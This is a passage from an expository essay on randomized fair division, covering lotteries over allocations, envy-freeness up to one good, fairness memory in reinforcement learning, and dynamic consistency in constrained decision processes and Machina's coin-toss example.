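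Here the planner can start with "Ann piano, Bob bicycle, Carol desk", which gets a weight of 1/2. The rest of the table splits equally between "Ann bicycle, Bob desk, Carol piano" and "Ann desk, Bob bicycle, Carol piano", so they get 1/4 each. Picking in a random order can produce the same three allocations, but with probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. This change in the probabilities is enough to remove Ann's envy.

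As with occupancy measures, the possible tables form a polytope whose corners are deterministic. For the two identical goods, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of each good, and the theorem splits this table only into allocations that give them one each. The same table would also be an average of "both to Ann" and "both to Bob", so everyone's chances don't determine how fair the results will be.

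Budish and co-authors published a more general version in 2013. As Babaioff and colleagues summarize it, a planner can carry out any table of chances with a lottery in which the value each person gets differs from their expected value by at most the value of one good.

### Equal chances with limited envy

When goods can't be divided, someone may have to envy someone else. A weaker requirement is *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1), which lets Ann envy Bob only if removing one good from Bob's collection would end her envy. Tossing a coin for a single good satisfies EF1, because the winner has nothing left once that good is removed. Tossing one coin for two goods, with the winner taking both, doesn't satisfy it, because the loser would still envy the winner for the remaining good.

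Freeman and colleagues proved that a lottery can be exactly envy-free ex ante while every allocation it can produce satisfies EF1. They let people eat until each has eaten the equivalent of one good, draw an allocation for that round, and then repeat with the remaining goods. Whatever Ann gets in one round is worth at least as much to her as anything Bob gets in the next, because otherwise she would have eaten Bob's good instead. Her first good therefore makes up for his second, her second for his third, and so on. Only Bob's first good is unmatched, and removing it ends any envy she has.

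This method can miss trades that would help everyone. Suppose Ann ranks four goods in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and Bob ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The method leaves Ann with a 1/4 chance of good 3 and Bob with a 1/4 chance of good 2, and both would gladly swap these chances. In *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, Aziz (2020) solves this by letting everyone finish eating before any draw. He then treats each person as several people, one for each round, and splits the larger table with Birkhoff's method. In this example, the planner tosses a coin to decide whether Ann gets goods 1 and 2 and Bob gets 3 and 4, or Ann gets 2 and 4 and Bob gets 1 and 3.

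EF1 is a weak protection if some goods are much more valuable than others. In a version of an example by Babaioff and colleagues, ten people share nine flats worth 10 each and ten small prizes worth about 1 each. Someone has to go without a flat, and could get all ten prizes in compensation. But Aziz's method gives nobody more than two goods, so this person gets prizes worth about 2. EF1 permits this because they would not envy anyone with a flat and a prize if the flat were removed.

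They therefore measure results against the *maximin share*, which is the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into one pile per person and receiving the worst pile. In the example, it is 10 for everyone. Their lottery gives each person at least an equal share of the total value in expectation, and at least half of their maximin share in every outcome. Here, everyone gets the full 10. For $n$ people, the planner never needs to draw from more than $n$ allocations.

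The same guarantee holds for a slightly higher benchmark, which is an equal share of the total after capping each good's value at that share. No method can guarantee everyone more than a fraction $n/(2n-1)$ of this benchmark. For example, when ten people divide 19 identical goods, an equal share is 1.9 goods, but someone gets at most one, or about 53% of that share.

None of these guarantees helps the patient who loses the draw for a kidney. If Ann and Bob each sort one kidney into two piles, one pile is always empty, so each has a maximin share of zero. Every allocation also satisfies EF1. A planner can combine fair chances with fairer results only if she has enough goods to divide.

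### Where impossibility begins

Adding a strict efficiency requirement can make fair chances impossible. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which Ann values two goods at 1 and 2, and Bob values them at 1 and 3. EF1 requires the planner to give each person one good. If the planner tosses a coin to decide who gets the second good, each person expects half of the total value by their own valuation.

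But suppose the planner also requires that no lottery could improve on the final allocation. If Ann wins the better good, she could swap a 1/2 chance of it for Bob's lesser good. Her expected value would stay at 2, and his would rise from 1 to 1.5. The new requirement therefore rules out giving Ann the better good and leaves the planner no choice to randomize. Ann always gets the lesser good, which is worth a third of the total to her.

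The same kind of efficiency conflicts with the maximin guarantee. Babaioff and colleagues prove that if no other lottery could raise one person's expected value without lowering someone else's, every allocation the lottery can produce may leave someone with barely more than $1/n$ of their maximin share. The planner has to decide whether a gain in expected value is worth a very poor result for one person. In the example with flats and prizes, efficiency would require giving each prize to the person who likes it slightly more than the others do, so nobody could receive all ten as compensation.

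Ordinary efficiency, which compares allocations only with other allocations and not with lotteries, causes fewer problems. In 2020, Freeman and colleagues couldn't determine whether it is compatible with both EF1 and ex-ante envy-freeness. Aziz proved that the three are incompatible if the lottery must be envy-free for *all* values that fit people's rankings. He also showed that checking whether a lottery over allocations that are both EF1 and efficient can produce a given table of chances is NP-hard.

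A planner might also want stricter limits on envy in the results. *Envy-freeness up to any good* (EFX) requires Ann's envy to disappear whichever good she ignores, even the least valuable. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues, 2025) studies EFX for people with *lexicographic* preferences. These people would rather have their favorite good than all the others together, and they apply the same rule to their second favorite, and so on. Even for these simple preferences, there may be no lottery that satisfies both EFX in every outcome and ex-ante envy-freeness for all values that fit the rankings.

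Kavitha and colleagues guarantee EFX and efficiency in every outcome by relaxing ex-ante envy-freeness slightly, so that each person values their own expected share at no less than 90% of anyone else's. With more than 19 people, the bound rises to $1 - 2/(n+1)$, which is 98% for 99 people. For large groups, their method stops the eating slightly early, so that the draw gives one good to everyone except one person, who then gets everything left over. With lexicographic preferences, EFX means that nobody envies a person who has more than one good. Everyone else prefers the good they drew to all the leftovers, so the result is EFX. It is not yet known whether a lottery can combine EFX with exact ex-ante envy-freeness for these preferences.

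### Goods that arrive one at a time

All these methods require knowing every good in advance. But a food bank may have to give away each delivery as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) prove that in this setting, randomizing can't improve a guarantee that has to hold in every outcome.

If a randomized rule gives such a guarantee, some deterministic rule does too. One such rule puts the people in a fixed order and gives each good to the first person who has a positive probability of getting it under the randomized rule, given what has happened so far. Every sequence of choices this rule makes is one the randomized rule could also have made, so the guarantee still holds. The argument resembles the one for almost-sure constraints, where both actions in a random choice have to be safe.

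This means no randomized rule can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of EF1 in every outcome, because Neoh and Teh had shown that no deterministic rule can. Under this weaker standard, someone's own goods only have to be worth that fraction of what remains after the removal. Chen and Long ask how often a randomized rule can succeed. For EF1, no randomized rule can guarantee a success rate above $(n+1)/2n$, which is 75% for two people and 55% for ten. For EFX, the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

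Chen and Long get better results for a weaker standard, which lets each person add the best good they missed before comparing their total with an equal share. Giving each good to a person drawn independently at random is exactly envy-free ex ante, but in the worst case, the expected fraction of an equal share that everyone reaches shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\log n$ as the number of people, $n$, grows. Chen and Long's rule is also exactly envy-free ex ante, and in very large groups it gives everyone at least about 38% of an equal share by this standard, with probability close to 1.

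The improvement comes from coordinating the draws. The rule offers each good to people in a fixed order, and each person accepts exactly one in every $k$ offers of similar value. Someone who has just missed several goods of similar value will therefore soon get one, while independent draws could pass them over many more times. The guarantee assumes that the sequence of goods doesn't depend on the draws, which rules out an opponent who watches the draws and chooses the next good to exploit them.

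### Taking turns

Policies raise the same issue, because two policies can both give everyone equal expected totals and still lead to very different results. Suppose a planner has ten identical goods and gives one each day to either Ann or Bob.

| Policy | Expected total for each | Expected total of whoever gets less | Probability of five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for all ten goods | 5 | 0 | 0% |
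| A new coin toss every day | 5 | 3.8 | 25% |
| Taking turns | 5 | 5 | 100% |

All three policies are equally good in a CMDP with a floor on each person's expected total. Daily tosses partly even out, just as they kept the cost of Fast rounds closer to the budget than a single draw did. Taking turns removes the remaining inequality, but the planner has to remember who got the last good. With 11 goods, she can toss a coin to decide who goes first. Each person's expected total is then 5.5 goods, and their actual totals never differ by more than one. Memory can therefore make the actual totals more equal without changing the expected ones.

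Equal totals may not be enough for fairness if timing matters. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two plans for sending 80,000 doses of a vaccine to two countries over four months. In the first, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in the next two. In the second, both get 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, country B has none for two months. If a plan's score is the smaller of the two countries' running totals, averaged over the four months, the first plan scores 15,000 and the second 25,000. Tossing a coin to decide which country goes first would give them equal chances of receiving doses in every month, but one country would still have to wait two months.

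Alamdari and colleagues call fairness at the end of a run *long-term*, fairness at regular checks *periodic*, and fairness at every step *anytime*. They argue that fairness is often *non-Markovian*, which means that the current state alone isn't enough to judge it. They again add everyone's totals so far to the state, which lets the agent learn with standard methods as long as its fairness score adds up over time like a reward. They prove that a finite memory is enough only if the measure of how people are doing has finitely many values and a machine with finitely many states can compute it. A running total in an endless process doesn't meet this condition.

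The idea was tested in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut for an absent customer is wasted. The reward depends on the Nash welfare of the customers' doughnut totals so far. Rotating through the customers would waste doughnuts, so the agent has to consider both who is present and who has received fewer doughnuts.

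Learning this is slow because the agent meets so many different histories, with about 97 million possible combinations of totals by the end. Alamdari and colleagues reduced the problem by reusing each experience. If a customer gets a doughnut when the totals are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, the agent can also work out what the same action would have done with different totals. Over ten training runs, this method reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods they tried, including a neural network that had to learn what to remember. The task is simple enough that the researchers could also program the optimal turn-taking rule by hand, without any learning, and they used it as a benchmark.

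### How long to remember

The totals keep growing in longer runs, which makes learning harder. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the agent gradually forget. If $u_i^t$ is what person $i$ gets at step $t$, the agent's record is

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p\, Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

where $\gamma_p$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma_p = 1$ the agent remembers everything, and with $\gamma_p = 0$ it considers only the current step. For values below 1, the record can never exceed $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most anyone can get in one step. If $u_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma_p$ is 0.99, the record stays below 100 however long the run lasts, and a benefit counts half as much after about 69 steps. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the limit is 10 and a benefit loses half its weight in fewer than seven steps.

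In their experiment, an agent gave out two goods per step to ten people, two of whom usually valued the goods more than the others. An agent with a perfect memory learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents that gradually forgot still learned fair policies in the longer runs. When the goal was Nash welfare, $\gamma_p = 0.9$ was enough, but helping the worst-off person required a longer memory, with $\gamma_p = 0.99$.

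This is good evidence that large totals can make learning fail, but it doesn't show that fairness over long runs requires forgetting. Every agent trained for a million steps, enough for only 100 of the longest runs, so the agent with perfect memory had little practice with large totals. Kumar and Yeoh also didn't test a memory that records only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off. Alamdari and colleagues included this kind of memory in their doughnut experiment. Its numbers stay small as long as the policy is fair.

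Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Ann is alone for ten steps and gets a good each time, and then Bob joins. A planner who remembers everything and always helps whoever has less will give Bob the next ten goods. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the planner gives Bob five and then returns to Ann. Kumar and Yeoh consider this an advantage, since Ann took nothing from Bob while he was away. But if Bob had been there all along and the planner had ignored him, the same rule would make up for only half of what he missed. The record is identical in both cases, so the planner must treat them the same way whatever the value of $\gamma_p$. Kumar and Yeoh support forgetting with research showing that people forgive old wrongs more easily than recent ones, but they also say that a full memory is especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities still matter.

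## Should the result of the random draw stand?

An agent that draws at random to stay within a budget has to accept what it draws. Suppose the agent that chooses once between Fast and Slow, with a budget of 0.3, has drawn Slow. It hasn't spent anything yet. If it solves the problem again from here, the best policy is once more to choose Fast with probability 0.3, which earns 5.8, while accepting Slow earns only 4. So it draws again. But if the agent allows itself a second draw whenever the first selects Slow, the probability of Fast is

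$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51,$$

and so is the expected cost, which is well over budget. If it keeps drawing until it gets Fast, its expected cost is 1.

An agent that draws Fast and then solves the problem again would also reject its result, because choosing Fast with certainty has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit. If the agent rejected both results every time, it would never act.

A second draw keeps the agent within its budget if the agent plans for it. If each draw selects Fast with probability 0.163, drawing again after Slow brings the total probability of Fast to 0.3. The agent could also always draw twice and use only the second result. It exceeds the budget only if it sets the odds for one draw and then draws again because of the first result.

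### Haviv's example

The same conflict can arise when all the chance is in the environment. The standard example comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses it in detail. A process starts in state $x$. With probability 1/2 it enters a group of states that it can never leave, and with probability 1/2 it moves to state $y$. The agent has a choice only in $y$, where action $a$ leads to a second group and action $b$ to a third. The process can never leave these groups either. Each group contains some bad states, and the expected long-run share of time in bad states must be at most 0.125.

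| Group | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance, from $x$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | action $a$ in $y$ | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | action $b$ in $y$ | 20 | 0.1 |

(The example needs group 2's share to be at most 0.05, and the table takes it to be exactly that.)

Starting from $x$, a plan to choose $b$ in $y$ gives an expected share of $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which is too high. A plan to choose $a$ gives 0.125, which is exactly the limit, so any plan with even a small chance of $b$ would exceed it. But an agent that *starts* in $y$ should choose $b$, which keeps the share at 0.1 and earns twice as much as $a$. An agent that starts in $x$, arrives in $y$ and solves the problem again with the same limit will therefore reject the action that its optimal plan prescribes.

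If group 2's share were only 0.02, the best plan from $x$ would choose $b$ with probability 3/8. To stick to this plan, the agent would have to avoid solving the problem again when it reaches $y$, and then accept the result of the draw.

In an ordinary MDP neither temptation exists, because an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it can reach (Bellman's principle). Haviv's counterexample depends on groups of states that the process can't leave, but such groups are common in safety problems. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) considers agents that must reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe region low, and notes that the target and the unsafe region give these problems the same structure as Haviv's counterexample.

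### Carrying the budget forward

Chong and colleagues reply that the original plan is still optimal in $y$, but for a problem with a different limit. Let $B$ be the original limit, $q$ the probability that the plan leads to $y$, and $D$ the expected cost of the plan if the process goes elsewhere. The limit $B'$ that applies in $y$ must satisfy $qB' + (1-q)D = B$, so

$$B' = \frac{B - (1-q)\,D}{q}.$$

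In Haviv's example this is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$. Action $a$ meets the new limit and action $b$ doesn't.

No other way of continuing from $y$ can meet the adjusted limit and earn more. If one did, the agent could have written it into the original plan, which would then have earned more than the best plan while staying within the original limit, and that is impossible. The formal theorem of Chong and colleagues is less direct and assumes that a single Lagrange multiplier makes all the groups the process might end up in equally valuable. Haviv's example doesn't meet this condition, because group 1 earns nothing and exceeds the limit, while group 2 earns 10 and stays below it. The adjusted limit is still correct in that example, by the first argument.

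The same formula makes the draw between Fast and Slow final. After Slow, the remaining budget is $(0.3 - 0.3 \times 1)/0.7 = 0$, so the agent can't then choose Fast with any positive probability. After Fast, it is $(0.3 - 0.7 \times 0)/0.3 = 1$, exactly the cost of Fast. The agent may still respond to new information. For example, if a version of Fast with no cost became available after the agent drew Slow, the agent could switch to it with a budget of zero.

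The agent hasn't visited any bad states by the time it reaches $y$, yet Chong and colleagues describe the difference between 0.125 and 0.05 as the part of the limit that it "spent" on the way there. That 0.075 makes up for group 1, which the process can no longer enter. A carried budget therefore depends on a scenario that can no longer happen. Chong and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite Alexander Shapiro's requirement that optimal decisions shouldn't depend on such scenarios.

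It can also become absurdly generous. In another of their examples, someone wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If she doesn't win the lottery, she can live modestly and be broke 20% of the time, or buy a yacht and be broke 40% of the time. If she wins, she can save the money or enjoy herself more by squandering it. Suppose her chance of winning is 1/100 and she plans not to buy the yacht. Her limit after a win is then

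$$\frac{0.3 - 0.99 \times 0.2}{0.01} = 10.2,$$

or 1,020% of the time, which is no limit at all. She may squander everything, and the size of the prize has nothing to do with it. She can afford to be reckless only because she was so unlikely to win. (This assumes that she won't toss a coin over the yacht, which could use up the spare part of the limit.)

### Imposing the limit again

The alternative is to apply the same limit after every history. The agent then has no reason to change its policy later. Ho and colleagues proved that, in their version, it doesn't need to randomize either.

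In their rover example, changing plans can waste reward as well as break limits. If the rover sets out for tunnel A under a limit that applies on average, but solves the problem again after seeing signs of rocks, it will turn to tunnel B. On average it then earns less than if it had chosen B from the beginning.

Repeating the limit avoids this, but it forces the agent with a budget of 0.3 to choose Slow. In Haviv's example it rules out every policy, because half the time the process enters group 1, where the share of bad states is 0.2 and the agent can't change it.

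Haviv's own proposal, a limit on the long-run share of time in every run, has the same drawback. It works well for the lottery winner, who may no longer squander her money. In a variation on that story, it lets a winner buy a yacht that would be too risky for anyone else. But as Haviv pointed out, no policy satisfies the limit in the example he invented to motivate it.

Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what a decision can affect. The choice in $y$ does not affect group 1, so the limit should apply to groups 2 and 3 separately. Action $b$ is then optimal whether the agent starts in $x$ or in $y$. But the overall share of bad states rises to 0.15. That is acceptable if 0.125 was meant as a standard for the agent's decisions, but not if a regulator needs the overall average to stay below 0.125, because the proposal drops that requirement.

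### The mother's coin

The best-known case of this kind about fairness is in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but like Diamond's planner she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, which she is about to do.

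Bradley and Stefánsson calculate in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if she agrees, Benjamin's overall chance rises to 3/4 and Abigail's falls to 1/4, assuming she would not have tossed again if Benjamin had won the first toss. If the mother tossed again every time he lost, he would be certain to get the treat in the end. If she also gave in to Abigail's complaints, neither child would ever get it.

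Machina's mother refuses to toss the coin again because Benjamin has already had his chance. Her refusal is consistent with her original preference for a toss. She rejected giving Abigail the treat without one, and giving it to Abigail after a fair toss that Benjamin could have won is a different option.

*Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) applies this reply to a game. A random device offers a player either a whole pie or nothing, with equal chances, and a passive second player gets the rest. If the first player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A player who cares only about equal results will reject an offer of nothing, so that the other player doesn't end up ahead. But a player who cares about equal expected shares can accept it, because she might have been offered the whole pie.

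They think people most likely judge the procedure before the draw, when they can see all the possibilities, and the result afterwards. They supported this by combining separate experiments on the two stages, and in 2010 they knew of no study that had tested the full pattern directly. If they are right, fair draws need some form of commitment. For example, a firm that assigns attractive projects by lot could use contracts to keep the losers from backing out.

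### Looking only forward

The main objection to Machina's mother is that a rational person should look only at what can still happen. Decision theorists call this principle *consequentialism*, a narrower idea than the moral theory of the same name. This principle implies that the mother should ignore the first toss because it is over. She can now give the treat to Abigail or toss again, and she has said that she prefers a toss to simply giving either child the treat.

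Bradley and Stefánsson give a case where looking only forward makes a fair toss impossible. A planner can either give Ann a good worth 1 or toss a coin between Bob and Carol, with the winner getting 0.99. Suppose she prefers the toss because it spreads the chances over two people. If Bob wins, the choice is then between 0.99 for Bob and 1 for Ann, so a planner who looks only forward gives the good to Ann. If she foresees this, she won't toss the coin, and she ends up with the option she considers worse.

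Some critics conclude that her preference for the toss was irrational. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility with *money pumps*, series of trades that each look attractive but together leave someone with less money and nothing in return. A mother who would pay a cent to toss a coin rather than choose a child herself, and who considers only what can still happen, would have to pay another cent after every toss to toss again.

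But these arguments assume that the mother looks only forward, which Machina doesn't accept. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports that he thinks consequentialism is essentially the independence axiom applied over time, so someone who rejects the axiom has no reason to accept consequentialism. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) adds that what the person wants matters. If the mother values a fair chance in its own right, giving up something else to provide one doesn't show that she is irrational.

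Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that sticking to the result is best even when the planner could still abandon it. In their view, Bob and Carol both benefit from having had a real chance, and the loser keeps this benefit. Giving the good to Ann would destroy it, because then neither would ever have had a chance. The planner violates consequentialism if the benefit lies in the past, but she formally obeys it if her description of the result includes the fact that the good went to the winner of a fair draw. However, almost any refusal to reconsider could be described this way, a weakness shared by other attempts to count fairness as part of the result.

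Their view also explains why the planner should sometimes avoid information. She has to decide who gets heads before she knows how the coin landed. If she looks first, she is choosing between Bob and Carol herself.

This account doesn't settle when to start counting the chances. The chances of 3/4 and 1/4 are counted from before the first toss. Benjamin wants his mother to count from now, which would make a new toss give each child a chance of one half. To answer him, she needs a reason why the first toss changed something between the children. Bradley and Stefánsson mention one that they consider compatible with their own. On this view, the treat became Abigail's when the coin landed, and Benjamin no longer has a claim to it.

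### Budgets and claims

Chong and colleagues relate Haviv's problem to investment planning and changing tastes, and Trautmann and Wakker relate theirs to saving and dieting. The formula for the adjusted limit applies to both constrained problems and fair lotteries, though neither paper connects the two.

Suppose the mother requires each child to have at least a 1/2 chance of the treat. After Abigail wins, the formula gives each child a new minimum:

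$$\text{Benjamin: } \frac{0.5 - 0.5 \times 1}{0.5} = 0, \qquad \text{Abigail: } \frac{0.5 - 0.5 \times 0}{0.5} = 1.$$

Benjamin is owed no further chance, and Abigail is owed the treat. This matches the mother's answer. Benjamin is asking her to apply the original minimum again now. That would make it impossible to hand over the treat, just as repeating the limit left no feasible policy in Haviv's example.

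In both cases, the agent values an average over everything the plan could have led to. Anyone who solves the problem again from the present leaves out the possibilities that didn't happen, and so gets the average wrong. Shapiro's complaint therefore applies to the mother as much as to the agent in $y$, since both let their decision depend on something that can no longer happen.

The cases differ in whether anyone can object when the result changes. Suppose separate draws give one of two identical vans Fast and the other Slow. If the dispatcher swaps the results, the total reward and cost stay the same and nobody loses anything. If the mother swaps her children's results, the total also stays the same, but Abigail can say that the treat was hers. She could agree to another toss, but her mother and Benjamin can't agree to it for her.

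A company can also correct for a mistaken redraw. If it wrongly allows second draws on the first 500 of 1,000 deliveries, it should expect to choose Fast 255 times instead of 150. It can then lower the probability of Fast to 0.09 for the other 500, which brings the expected total back to 300. Abigail, however, does not benefit from better odds for another child. Her mother could promise her the next treat, but that would be compensation for a wrong, and the company has nobody to compensate.

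If the hospital with one free bed drew lots a second time, it would change the odds, just as a second draw would with Fast and Slow. The patient who won the first draw would also have her own complaint, even if the hospital adjusted the odds for later patients so that its averages came out right.
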